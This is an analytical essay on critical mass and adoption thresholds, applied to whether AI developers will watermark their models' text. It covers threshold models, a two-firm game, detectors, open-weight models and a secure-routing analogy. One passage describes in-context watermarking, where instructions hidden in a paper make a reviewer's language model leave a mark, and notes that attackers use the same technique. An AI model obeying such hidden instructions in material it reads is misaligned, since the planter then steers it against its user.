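If D's threshold rises from 5% to 10%, E still adopts, but no other developer will join at 5% coverage, so adoption stops there. Developers that produce 95% of the output stay out because one of them has become slightly more cautious. Critical mass is now 10% of output, since D would join at that level and the others would follow.

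Suppose a regulator compels C to adopt. Coverage rises to 25%, D joins and raises it to 40%, and A and B follow. Compelling A, B or D instead would have the same result. But recruiting many small firms might achieve nothing, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to critical mass, just as it is to a measure's value. If E were ten separate firms, each with 0.5% of output, and all ten adopted, then ten of the industry's fourteen developers would have watermarks, but coverage would be only 5%, too low for D to join.

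In the original version of the example, the estimates for D and C need to be accurate, because D needs 5% coverage and finds exactly 5%, and C needs 20% and finds exactly 20%. A small error about either could turn a forecast of complete success into one of failure. An error of a few points about B would not matter, because B needs only 30% and finds 40%. A forecast that gives the probability of each outcome is more useful than a single figure for critical mass. If the assessor thinks that D and C each have an independent 50% chance of finding enough coverage when their turn comes, then adoption has a 50% chance of stopping at 5%, a 25% chance of stopping at 20% and a 25% chance of reaching everyone.

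Differences between members also reduce the number of contributors a shared project needs. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) shows this with the example of a group that wants to buy a $125 software package. If everyone will give $5, the purchase takes 25 people. If contributions vary around an average of $5, the 20 most generous members of a group of 100 can pay for it, and in a group of 10,000 the 16 most generous can. The larger group needs fewer people because it contains more unusually generous ones. This holds only for goods that cost about the same however many people benefit.

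The same paper gives a reason for caution about small industries. Suppose one person in a hundred is willing and able to pay for the whole of some shared good. A group of 1,000 almost certainly contains such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing one, and a group of ten has only about a 10% chance. By the same arithmetic, the chance for a group of five is about 5%. An industry with a few large developers may therefore have none willing to start, even if one or two would be enough.

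Output is a misleading measure if developers pay more attention to some rivals than to others. In Granovetter's example, someone who will riot once half the crowd has joined sees 48 rioters among 100 people. Of this person's 20 friends in the crowd, 15 are rioting. If each friend counts twice, the share of rioters appears to be 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in. A developer that mainly watches its closest competitor might likewise adopt well before coverage reaches its stated threshold, or hold back until long after.

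Firms do not apply thresholds exactly, and in a large group this can help adoption. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes joined too early, joined too late or dropped out by mistake. In groups of 100 whose thresholds followed Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when members applied their thresholds exactly. With an average error rate of 3%, virtually all of them reached full participation within 25 rounds, because people who joined too early filled the gaps between thresholds. In groups of ten, however, the outcome was still hard to predict after 100 rounds. A handful of AI developers is closer to the group of ten, so an advocate cannot count on errors to fill a gap like the one in front of D.

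### How the cost of adoption changes critical mass

Economists developed a similar theory from the demand for telephones. In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories analysed how a new communications service might get started and found that the same price could typically support several sizes of network. In 1985 Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied competing networks, assuming that buyers correctly predict each network's size. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, made the same assumption and worked out how the cost of joining affects the sizes a network can have.

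A simplified version of their model has 100 firms, ranked from most to least by how much each would gain if all of them adopted. The first would gain $99,000, the second $98,000, and so on down to zero. If only some firms adopt, each adopter's gain is its full gain multiplied by the fraction of firms that adopt. The twentieth firm therefore gains $16,000 when the top 20 adopt (20% of $80,000), and the eightieth gains the same amount when the top 80 adopt (80% of $20,000).

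If adoption costs each firm $16,000, the number of adopters can therefore stay at zero, 20 or 80. *Critical Mass and Network Size with Application to the US Fax Market* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1995) also describes three possible network sizes at one price. The middle size, 20 firms, is unstable and is the critical mass. With ten adopters, the tenth gains only $9,000 and has reason to leave. With 30, the thirtieth gains $21,000, so more firms want to join.

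Cutting the cost to $9,000 lowers critical mass to ten firms and raises the upper resting point to 90. An advocate who cannot recruit more adopters may therefore still reach critical mass by making the measure cheaper, for instance with free software for attaching and checking marks. If the cost is above $25,000, no level of adoption can last, because the least keen adopter would always lose money.

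Economides and Himmelberg use "critical mass" for the size below which no network can last, whatever the price. In this example that is 50 firms, the size at which adopters will bear the highest cost, $25,000. The tipping level at a cost of $16,000 is only 20 firms, so anyone who borrows a figure from this literature should check which of the two it describes.

Economides and Himmelberg applied their theory to the American fax market. Average prices were above $2,000 in the early 1980s, fell to about $500 by 1985 and reached about $250 by 1987. These averages are well below the prices Grant gives. Demand grew by about 20% a year in the first half of the decade, then more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. The steepest fall in price came before the surge in sales. Economides and Himmelberg attributed the surge largely to the growing number of people with machines, but added that buyers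 may also have been waiting for prices to stop falling so fast.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. It rests on only 14 or 15 annual observations, and the estimates implied that each additional machine added more value to the network than the one before, even when millions were in use. The researchers called this result "somewhat troubling" and expected a more general model to give more reasonable estimates.

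### What experiments and an office trial found

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and see whether people reach the best outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil did this for a weakest-link good in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person repeatedly chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each person's pay depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Each earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only $0.10.

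Everyone did best if all chose 7, and nobody could gain by being the only one to choose a different number. Yet within a few rounds the lowest number in every large group had fallen to 1, and most people had lowered their choices to match. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7. This suggests that a measure every developer must adopt is much harder to achieve with fifteen developers than with two, even if none of them wants to cheat. The experiment does not show at what group size between two and fourteen the difficulty begins, and that range matters most for the leading AI developers.

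Centola and colleagues' *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention. The researchers divided 194 people into ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs and earned money when both proposed the same name for a person in a photograph, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added participants who always proposed a different name and made up 15% to 35% of the group. Minorities of about 25% or more won over most of the others, while smaller ones failed.

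Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting, although people often quote the 25% figure as a general rule. Participants in their game had no reason to prefer one name over another, so they lost nothing by switching once enough others had switched. A watermark, by contrast, costs money to build and run, and some customers may prefer a product without one. Each participant in the game also counted equally, whereas a quarter of AI developers could account for almost all of the industry's output or almost none of it.

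*Varieties of Social Influence* (Kraut, Rice and colleagues, 1998) provides evidence from a real workplace, a research company that offered its staff two video telephone systems, Cruiser and MTS, for 18 months. Both ran on the same equipment and had nearly the same features, but users of one could not call users of the other. Each began with about 18 users, mainly its developers and their close colleagues, and both grew at first. Cruiser eventually levelled off at about 80 active users, while MTS fell to zero.

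Kraut and colleagues used call records to examine what drove this. People made more calls on a system when more of their colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks, and fewer when more had used its rival. Differences in people's jobs and personal characteristics explained 7% of the variation in use of Cruiser and 3% for MTS. The number of other users explained a further 14% and 25%, respectively. Use within a person's own work group had an additional effect, particularly on people closely involved with their group. In interviews, staff said that more users gave them more people to call, and that watching colleagues taught them when a video call was acceptable.

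The trial suggests that critical mass is not a fixed number of adopters, since about 18 users were enough for one system and too few for the other. Cruiser won even though MTS had reached its first users about two months earlier. Kraut and colleagues suggest that this was because Cruiser's developers put more effort into advertising, recruitment and training. But they studied only one company, with technically skilled staff, and could not separate the effect of that effort from luck.

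None of these studies gives a figure for AI developers. Their participants did not lose customers by adopting, and none could profit from being the only one to stay out. A developer's threshold also depends on laws, customers and technical problems that change from month to month. The studies support the claim that groups with similar members and incentives can end up at opposite extremes of adoption.

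### Why critical mass is often visible only afterwards

Most estimates of critical mass come from innovations that have already spread. Cabral and Leite (1992) studied telex, a network for sending typed messages, in Portugal from 1962 to 1987. Subscriptions rose sharply in the late 1970s, and Cabral and Leite estimated that critical mass had been about 20% of the number of subscribers in 1987. Nobody could have used that figure in 1970, because the 1987 total was not yet known.

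The estimate is uncertain even in hindsight. Cabral and Leite list other possible causes of the rise, including recovery from the instability that followed Portugal's 1974 revolution, better terminals and the growth of foreign trade. Trade had a significant effect on demand in their tests. They also note that an S-curve can arise without any network effect if adopters differ from one another or are unsure whether the innovation will be profitable. A sudden rise in adoption is therefore weak evidence that an industry has passed a critical mass.

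Granovetter acknowledged that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. One remedy is to infer them from the order in which members of similar groups adopted, then use those members' characteristics to predict thresholds elsewhere. David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, the predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. But Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics in advance.

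An assessor of AI developers has much less evidence, because there are only a few large developers and a company's stated threshold may be a bargaining position. Past behaviour offers some guidance, but a developer that was quick to label images may be slow to watermark text. Kraut and colleagues, citing a 1994 survey by Katz and Shapiro, noted that economists had no widely accepted theory of when a market would tip.

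The amount of published work on critical mass can make the theory look better tested than it is. In their 2001 review, Oliver and Marwell found 223 journal citations of their own theory. About 66% mentioned it only in passing or appeared to do so, and about 26% cited a specific claim without its conditions. Only 19 articles, about 9%, summarised the theory in detail or built on it, and 13 of those presented formal models. Oliver and Marwell acknowledged that their models lacked detailed empirical support.

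A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces this point to Herbert Simon, who in 1954 analysed elections in which some voters prefer to back the likely winner. He found that more than one prediction could come true if voters believed it. In the survey example above, a credible forecast of 50% adoption would lead to 87% adoption, and an equally credible forecast of 30% would lead to 8%. This gives advocates a reason to exaggerate their support, and developers a reason to ask for signed commitments or public evidence of use before believing such claims.

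Hidden adoption attracts few followers. Granovetter suggests that villagers who take up family planning may hide it because they fear being known as one of the few who do. Similarly, a developer that tests a watermark privately, or shares incident reports with one partner in confidence, gives its rivals no reason to follow. Publishing what firms already do could therefore increase adoption without changing any firm's threshold.

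All these methods assume that a firm that joins at one level of adoption will still want to take part at every higher level. Granovetter notes that this is not always true. A diner may avoid an empty restaurant, enter a half-full one and walk away from one with a long queue. In such cases adoption may never settle, because some members leave as others join. Similarly, a developer might watermark its text while a growing number of rivals do so, then stop once nearly all of them have joined and customers who want unmarked text have few other suppliers.

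## Text watermarks and the developers who gain by holding out

Some customers do not want a watermark in their text, and each developer that adopts one leaves them with fewer alternatives. Suppose ten developers have 1,000 customers each, and 50 of each developer's customers would leave rather than accept a watermark. If one developer adopts, the 50 who leave spread across nine rivals, and each rival grows by about 0.6%. If nine adopt, 450 customers move to the tenth, which grows by 45%. A developer therefore gains most by holding out when almost all the others have adopted.

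An assessor can look for likely hold-outs by listing everyone the measure affects, then comparing what each pays and gains at low and high adoption. For text watermarks, the list might look like this:

| Party | When few developers mark text | When most developers mark text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that marks | Pays for the watermark and detector, and loses some customers | Has the same costs, and loses those customers until the last rival joins |
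| Hold-out | Pays nothing and gains a few customers | Pays nothing and may gain many |
| Customer who is open about using AI | Notices little | Notices little |
| Customer who does not want AI use to show | Switches easily | Must accept the mark or use one of the few unmarked models |
| Teacher, editor or other reader | Can confirm that some text is AI-made | Can also learn something from a missing mark |

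Readers benefit most when the last few developers adopt watermarks, but bear none of the costs. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that a developer whose users can move to an unmarked competitor may bear the costs of a watermark without receiving its full social benefit.

### From a 2022 proposal to the launches of 2026

In 2022 Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that changes only the source of the model's random choices. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scheme works. A secret key and the last few words determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate for the next word, and R looks random to anyone without the key. The model then picks the word with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that word.

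Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many different contexts, it would still write "overcast" 60% of the time. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers for the words in a passage. These numbers average one half in ordinary text and more in marked text. In the original scheme, the same prompt and key always produced the same answer. Google's SynthID-Text uses a different selection procedure that restores variety.

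According to a report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, Google announced in May 2024 that SynthID would mark text as well as images. The technology is meant to identify AI-generated content, and Google has released the text version as open-source software for other developers.

OpenAI also had a text watermark by 2024 but did not release it. Insiders put its accuracy at 99.9% on long enough passages, according to The Decoder. Search Engine Journal, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that a company survey found strong worldwide support for AI detection tools, but almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. Publicly, OpenAI stressed that determined users could get round the watermark. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, it also worried about stigmatising AI as a writing aid for non-native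 English speakers.

The EU changed developers' incentives with its rules on marking AI output, which took effect on 2 August 2026. That month Anthropic announced that new Claude models would mark their text, and gave compliance with the AI Act as its reason. It had signed the accompanying code of practice in July, one of about 190 signatories. It marked text worldwide because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and said it would continue to evaluate other approaches. Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August.

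Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that OpenAI was marking mainly images and audio when Anthropic made its announcement. On 5 October OpenAI announced a text watermark for eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in the EU. Customers who build its models into other software through the API can turn the mark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI also cited the AI Act. Rijo quotes OpenAI as explaining that a regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and that API customers can decide how marking fits their own legal obligations. OpenAI added that views on the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks were still developing.

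According to Information Age, Google now marks most of its AI-generated text, and Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that have agreed to the EU rules. Meta published a paper and code for its own text watermark, TextSeal, in May 2026. Neither the paper nor Meta's agreement to the rules shows that text from Meta's products carries the watermark.

Evidence about other developers is thinner. TIMEWELL (2026), a vendor's column updated in November, describes xAI's Grok as slower than its rivals to mark text, but does not establish what Grok does now. There is little public evidence that Chinese developers put watermarks in their models' word choices. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels and file metadata, but these can be lost when someone copies the text elsewhere. An assessor should record these firms' status as unknown rather than assume they are hold-outs.

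Some firms that have not yet adopted text watermarks may be waiting for the cost to fall. Google's code is already free to use, and OpenAI plans to release its own as open source, so a late adopter can avoid much of the development work. Developers waiting for free software will probably adopt watermarks once they have it, but those that earn money from customers who want unmarked text may not.

### A game between two developers

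A simple game shows how these incentives combine. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to watermark their text. The payoffs are invented and measure each firm's gain or loss compared with a market in which neither firm watermarks. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B marks | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| A holds out | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

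If developer B watermarks its text, developer A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by holding out. If B holds out, A loses 2 by watermarking and breaks even by holding out. A therefore does better by holding out, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both hold out and earn nothing, although each would earn 3 if both watermarked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator fines hold-outs 1.5. If B marks, A earns 3 by marking and only 2.5 by holding out. If B holds out, A loses 2 by marking and 1.5 by holding out. Each firm now does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable if both mark or if neither does. Any fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. A fine above 2 makes marking the better choice whatever the other firm does.

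In the coordination problem, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a fine of f, a firm does better by marking if it thinks the chance that its rival will mark is greater than 2 − f. That chance must be above 50% if the fine is 1.5, but only above 10% if the fine is 1.9. Firms will also discount a fine they might escape. If a regulator catches only one hold-out in four, a fine of 6 has the same expected cost as a certain fine of 1.5.

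The two problems need different remedies. In the dilemma, reassuring A does not help, because even if A is certain that B will mark, it holds out and earns 4. Pledges and joint statements will produce little marking unless something also changes the payoffs, such as a fine or a private benefit worth more than 1. In the coordination problem, a believable promise from B is enough to make marking A's best choice. Advocates there can focus on public commitments and a shared launch date instead of seeking a higher penalty.

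Firms that compete for years have another way out of the dilemma. Suppose B will mark for as long as A does, and stop for good if A stops. If A stops, it gains 1 in the first year but loses 3 in every later year. A does better to keep marking if it values each year at more than a quarter as much as the year before. This only works if B can tell that A has stopped, which is difficult when only A can read A's watermark.

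The outcome changes again if customers who want unmarked text are so valuable that a lone hold-out earns 6 instead of 4. With a fine of 2.5, a firm whose rival marks earns 3.5 by holding out and 3 by marking. If its rival holds out, it loses 2.5 by holding out and 2 by marking. Each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so the stable outcome is for one to mark and the other to hold out, and there is no critical mass. This resembles the example of ten developers, where the last one to stay out gains 450 customers.

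Marking by region creates another difference between firms. Suppose that a quarter of each firm's business, and of its original payoffs, comes from the EU, and that B marks only its EU text. If A marks everywhere, it earns 0.75 in the EU and loses 1.5 elsewhere. If A could mark only its EU text, it would keep the gain and avoid the loss. Anthropic has been in a similar position to A since October, so on these figures it would have a reason to develop regional marking. An assessor should therefore not assume that its worldwide coverage is permanent.

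### Whether customers leave marked models

If few customers leave a developer that is alone in watermarking its text, it loses little, hold-outs gain little extra, and a small fine would be enough to make watermarking worthwhile. OpenAI's survey suggested that many would leave, but it recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. Anthropic's launch was a better test, because dissatisfied customers could switch to ChatGPT, whose text did not yet have a watermark.

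Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises a *Business Insider* report that found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled Claude subscriptions over the watermark. *Business Insider* interviewed four of them, some of whom provided confirmation that they had cancelled. Anthropic said it had seen no broader rise in cancellations. Gizmodo said the cancellations might be "a blip", noting that users often claim to be leaving AI companies and that some of these users also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the chief executive's wife.

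These reports don't show a loss on the scale that OpenAI's survey suggested. But they cover only the first few days, and the most important figure comes from the company itself. Anthropic also told customers that its major rivals had signed the same code, so they may have stayed because they expected other developers to follow. A business that has built its software around Claude may need months to switch.

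The reasons people gave for leaving help to identify a hold-out's potential customers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Business Insider* report, describes several of these reasons. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared that a mark would remain on original writing that Claude had only translated or spell-checked. He was moving to Grok and the coding tool Cursor. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a Czech freelance developer, worried that marked code could trigger penalty clauses in his contracts and began looking at Chinese providers. Santiago Rivera Martínez, who runs a digital agency, objected to depending on a supplier that could change its rules.

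Some of these fears overstate what the watermark does. According to Anthropic, light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words in a text for a reliable signal, and code carries less of the mark than ordinary prose. But a translation carries it, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who has Claude translate their own writing could therefore face questions about authorship without having hidden anything.

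The objection that watermarks make text worse is weaker than it was. *SoK*, a survey of language-model watermarks by Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), concluded that adoption had been held back because watermarks made models less useful. Some earlier methods favour certain words, which distorts the model's writing. Newer methods aim to leave each word's probability unchanged. Google tested SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In Meta's tests of TextSeal, people made 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages and perceived no difference in quality. Both companies were testing their own watermarks, but they used different methods and reached similar results.

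For some users even a negligible change is too much. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) argues that a writing tool should not give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where text came from. Better evidence about average quality is unlikely to satisfy that objection. It also won't satisfy people who fear exposure, who have a stronger reason to leave if the watermark survives more editing and works on shorter passages.

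One proposal is to change how people use watermarks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) distinguishes forensic use, which tries to identify the origin of a particular document, from monitoring synthetic content across a whole ecosystem. Employees have less reason to oppose marking if it doesn't risk surveillance of their own work. Monitoring can also be less accurate on each item because, as Phan and colleagues explain, a weak signal can become statistically meaningful when an analyst combines many outputs. However, the same key can usually serve both purposes, so customers would have to trust whoever controls the detector not to check individual documents. Monitoring would also do little to help a teacher judge whether one essay is synthetic.

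### Detectors that read only one developer's mark

Each detector reads only its own developer's mark, so how useful marking is to a school or newspaper depends on how many developers mark their text and whether the school or newspaper has access to enough detectors. Sharing a method does not solve this if developers use different keys, as Anthropic does with its version of Google's SynthID-Text.

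Like Anthropic, OpenAI currently restricts access to its text detector, and it considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It kept the detector off the public web because it could miss marks or give false positives. Phan and colleagues note that keeping detectors private also makes a mark harder to forge. But outsiders must then trust the developer's own account of the results.

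Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. Ten detectors, each with an independent 1% false-positive rate, would together wrongly flag 9.6% of human-written texts. Keeping the combined rate near 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for each detector, and detectors set that strictly are more likely to miss genuine marks. The same problem can arise within one company if it gives each customer a separate key.

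Extra detectors do the most harm when watermarked text is rare. Phan and colleagues imagine a search of one million documents, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents would produce 900 correct flags and 999 false ones, so 47.4% of its flags would be right. With ten such detectors, false flags would rise to nearly 10,000. If each watermark could be found only by its own developer's detector, correct flags would stay at 900, and only about 8% of all flags would be right.

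A neutral body could make checking for watermarks easier. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that regulators need a trusted third party that can verify watermarks without relying on the model's developer. It proposes TTP-Detect, which looks for a watermark using only the text, without a secret key. The method worked across the watermarking schemes tested, though other schemes might require additional components. Alternatively, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it ran its detector correctly without revealing the key. Checkers would then not have to take the developer's word for the result, but they would still have to consult every developer.

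Developers' willingness to share detectors is another test of their incentives. A company can mark its text to comply with the law while letting few people check for the mark. Limiting access protects the company from complaints about false accusations and reassures customers who fear exposure, because most of their clients and teachers cannot use the detector. Anthropic's low reported customer losses may therefore partly reflect limited access. If it opens the detector to everyone, as its plans to expand access suggest it might, more customers could leave. An assessor should measure cancellations again then.

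### Open-weight models

Methods such as SynthID-Text watermark text while the model is choosing words, so whoever runs the model must apply them. A company can do this for every customer of its own service. But some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and they cannot apply the watermark for people who run those copies on their own computers. Google's open-source code makes watermarking easier, but using it is voluntary.

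An agreement among developers only indirectly affects people who have already downloaded a model. They have not signed it, and the developer may not know who they are and cannot recall their copies. A fine on the developer can influence only its future releases. Even if every company signed, models published before the agreement would remain available.

Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the model itself, so that it appears without separate software. Phan and colleagues describe several versions, but warn that later changes to a model can weaken the watermark. A developer could still promise to include one in future releases. This would help with users who run the model as released, but offers less assurance about those who modify it.

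Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which makes watermarking easier because the host controls how the model generates text. The host can apply a watermark and provide a detector. Advocates should therefore ask hosting companies, as well as model developers, to sign an agreement. Careless users take whatever a convenient service gives them, so hosts could watermark much of their text that developers cannot. This would do little to stop someone determined to deceive who has a private copy of a capable model.

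Open-weight models also affect commercial developers' incentives. In the example of ten developers, the 500 customers who dislike watermarks have no alternative once all ten adopt them. If a good open-weight model is available, some of these customers will switch to it, and the ten firms will lose more customers from universal adoption than they expected. But the last commercial hold-out will also gain fewer than 450 customers, because it must share them with the open model. Which effect matters more depends on how good the open model is and how easily ordinary customers can use it.

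### Testing an incentive theory against the launches

*Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) argues that misaligned incentives explain why developers had adopted so few text watermarks. It identifies three barriers: the risk of losing business to competitors, disputes over who controls detection tools, and problems in attributing text. It proposes looking for particular uses in which everyone who must cooperate also benefits.

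The launches provide evidence of all three barriers. OpenAI made marking the default only in the EU, where the law applied. A firm worried about competition would do the same, although OpenAI's stated reason was to learn from a limited launch. Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their detectors. Customers' fears about proofreading and translation concern attribution, since a mark shows that a model was involved but not whose ideas the text contains.

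The theory was less accurate about where adoption would occur. Liu and colleagues expected text watermarks to gain ground in narrow settings, such as removing AI text from training data or letting users choose to show where their text came from. OpenAI's option for API customers resembles the second. But Anthropic's worldwide marking and OpenAI's EU default cover general-purpose products, and both companies adopted them because of a legal duty. Law can evidently produce broad adoption before most of the parties' interests align. But Google was marking Gemini's text before the EU rules applied, so a legal duty was not necessary in every case.

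Private benefits may help explain why some developers adopt watermarks without a fine. Liu and colleagues think developers have a natural interest in watermarks that protect their models from copying. For example, if a competitor trains a model on TextSeal-marked output without permission, a practice known as unauthorised distillation, the new model inherits a trace that Meta can detect. Meta gets this benefit whether or not other developers mark their text. In the two-firm game, a private benefit worth more than 2 would make marking worthwhile whatever the other firm did, just as a fine would. But Anthropic and OpenAI cited the law when they launched their watermarks, so there is no direct evidence that protection against copying motivated them.

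Liu and colleagues give in-context watermarking as an example of a better-aligned measure. A conference organiser hides instructions in a paper before sending it to reviewers. If a dishonest reviewer gives the paper to a language model to write the review, the model follows the instructions and leaves a detectable mark in the review. The organiser can detect misuse, other users see no change in quality, and the developer does not have to run its own watermark.

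Hiding instructions in a document reduces the need for agreement among developers but does not remove it. Models must still follow the instructions, and developers have good reason to train models to ignore them, because attackers use the same technique. A reviewer could also choose a model that ignores them. The method may suit a conference or a classroom, where one organiser controls the document, but a newspaper cannot use it to check whether an article from a stranger came from an AI.

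Two future decisions would provide better evidence about developers' motives. If Anthropic limits marking to the EU once it can do so reliably, competitive pressure will look more important than its small reported losses suggest. If many API customers outside the EU turn on OpenAI's watermark, that will show that some businesses want marked text even when no law requires it.

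## Choosing who should adopt first

The firm that most strongly supports a measure is not always the best one to recruit first. On an accelerating value curve, the earliest contributions achieve almost nothing alone, so Oliver and colleagues concluded that only a member with both a strong interest and large resources can start. Suppose that a builder owns 50 of the 1,000 homes in their school example and stands to lose $1 million if the school closes. The builder would be $900,000 better off paying the lawyer's whole $100,000 fee to keep it open. If every owner had only one home, nobody would start, because each would stand to lose only $20,000.

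Resources can matter more than enthusiasm. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, a rich member with a modest interest in the outcome often got a net benefit from contributing when a poorer member with a stronger interest did not, because a large contribution reaches further up the steep part of the curve, where each addition produces more. A small developer that strongly favours watermarks but produces 1% of the industry's text has the same problem as the poorer member.

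A starter can also count the contributions that its own will prompt from others. One homeowner in the example stands to lose $30,000 and has $10,000 to give. On a steeply accelerating curve, that $10,000 raises the chance of saving the school by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to the homeowner. But if it prompts others to give the remaining $90,000, the school is safe and the homeowner has a net gain of $20,000. A firm whose rivals watch it closely therefore has more reason to start than a firm of the same size whose rivals ignore it.

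Markus similarly observed that some people are more sought after than others as partners in interactive media. If a company's director answers only email, staff who need to reach the director have a reason to use it, whereas an enthusiast whom nobody needs to reach gives them no such reason.

On a decelerating curve, where each contribution adds less than the one before, starting is easy, but if the keenest members contribute early, the rest can free-ride. Suppose that two developers each have $1 million to spend on a shared watermark detector. The first million would pay for a detector that works on prose and provides 50% of the full benefit. The second would extend it to code and raise that to 70%. The full benefit is worth $6 million to the keen developer and $3 million to the less keen one.

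If the keen developer pays first, the second million would bring the lukewarm one only $600,000, so it keeps its money and the detector never covers code. If the lukewarm developer pays first, it gains $1.5 million. The keen one then gains $1.2 million from paying for the extension to code, so the industry gets both the detector and the extension. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, total contributions were as much as 20–30% lower when the most interested members went first than when they went last. The keenest usually go first, because everyone knows how much they want the good. One remedy is for a keen donor to promise to match what others give, so that the others have to pay first.

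### Why a secure route needs many networks

Nobody has tested these ideas on AI firms. The best-studied parallel is secure Internet routing. Researchers used a map of real networks to simulate what happens when different networks adopt first, and operators have since had more than a decade to act.

The Internet joins more than 75,000 separately run networks, according to *BGPsec* (2025), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding its own number to the path. The basic system does not verify any of this. A network can claim addresses that belong to someone else, or a short path that does not exist, and so attract traffic that it can then read or discard.

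One defence, *route-origin validation*, checks only the start of the path. An address holder publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce its addresses, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. A network that checks announcements can reject a false one even if its neighbours do not check.

Full *path validation* guards against the other kind of false announcement, one that misstates the path. Under the main standard, BGPsec, each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so the next can verify every step so far. If any network on the path does not sign, the chain of signatures breaks and later signatures cannot repair it. If a random half of all networks took part, only about 6% of four-network paths would be fully signed.

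Participants can't refuse unsigned routes without losing contact with everyone who has not adopted. An unsigned route, like an unmarked photograph, may still be genuine. Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, concluded in *Is Secured Routing a Market Failure?* (2022) that path validation becomes useful to an adopter only when the last operator joins.

### A simulated race for customers

In *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), Gill, Schapira and Goldberg proposed getting around this problem by having providers adopt path validation to win traffic, even if they didn't care about security.

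They used a December 2010 map of about 36,000 networks and added 16,000 links found at Internet exchange points. Each link connected either a customer to a provider it paid or two peers that carried traffic for each other's customers for free. About 85% of the networks were stubs, such as banks and universities, which have no customers of their own. About 6,000 were providers. Five large sources of content (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight) produced 10% of all traffic in the main simulation.

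The rules were as follows:

1. A network that has adopted still prefers cheap, short routes. It chooses a fully signed route only to break a tie between routes that are otherwise equally good.
2. In each round, every provider compares the customer traffic it carries now with what it would carry if it adopted. It adopts if the increase exceeds a threshold, which stands for the cost. In the main simulation this was 5%, so a provider carrying 100 units had to expect more than 105.
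3. A provider that adopts also equips its stub customers with a cheap version, which signs their own announcements but does not check anyone else's.
4. The process stops when no provider wants to change.

The first movers were the five content companies and five of the largest backbone providers: Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent. In one part of the map, two smaller providers offered Sprint equally good routes to the same customer. The one Sprint was not using adopted in the first round and took over the traffic. By the fourth round, the other provider had lost 3% of its original traffic across all destinations, and it adopted to win that traffic back. The map contained more than 6,500 such contests involving a first mover.

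In the first round, 548 providers adopted, and with their stub customers they brought the total to over 5,000 networks. By the end, 85% of all networks had adopted, including 80% of providers, and 65% of paths were fully signed. Few providers still had an advantage by then, because security no longer set them apart. Only 8% of providers finished with traffic more than 5% above their starting level, while those that never adopted lost 13% on average.

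This result depended on low costs. With a threshold below 5%, almost any set of first movers worked. From about 10% upwards, the choice of first movers mattered, and starting with the five best-connected providers led to more adoption than starting with 200 networks picked at random. With a threshold of 50%, even the 200 best-connected providers brought in only 53% of networks. Stubs running the cheap version made up 96% of the networks that took part.

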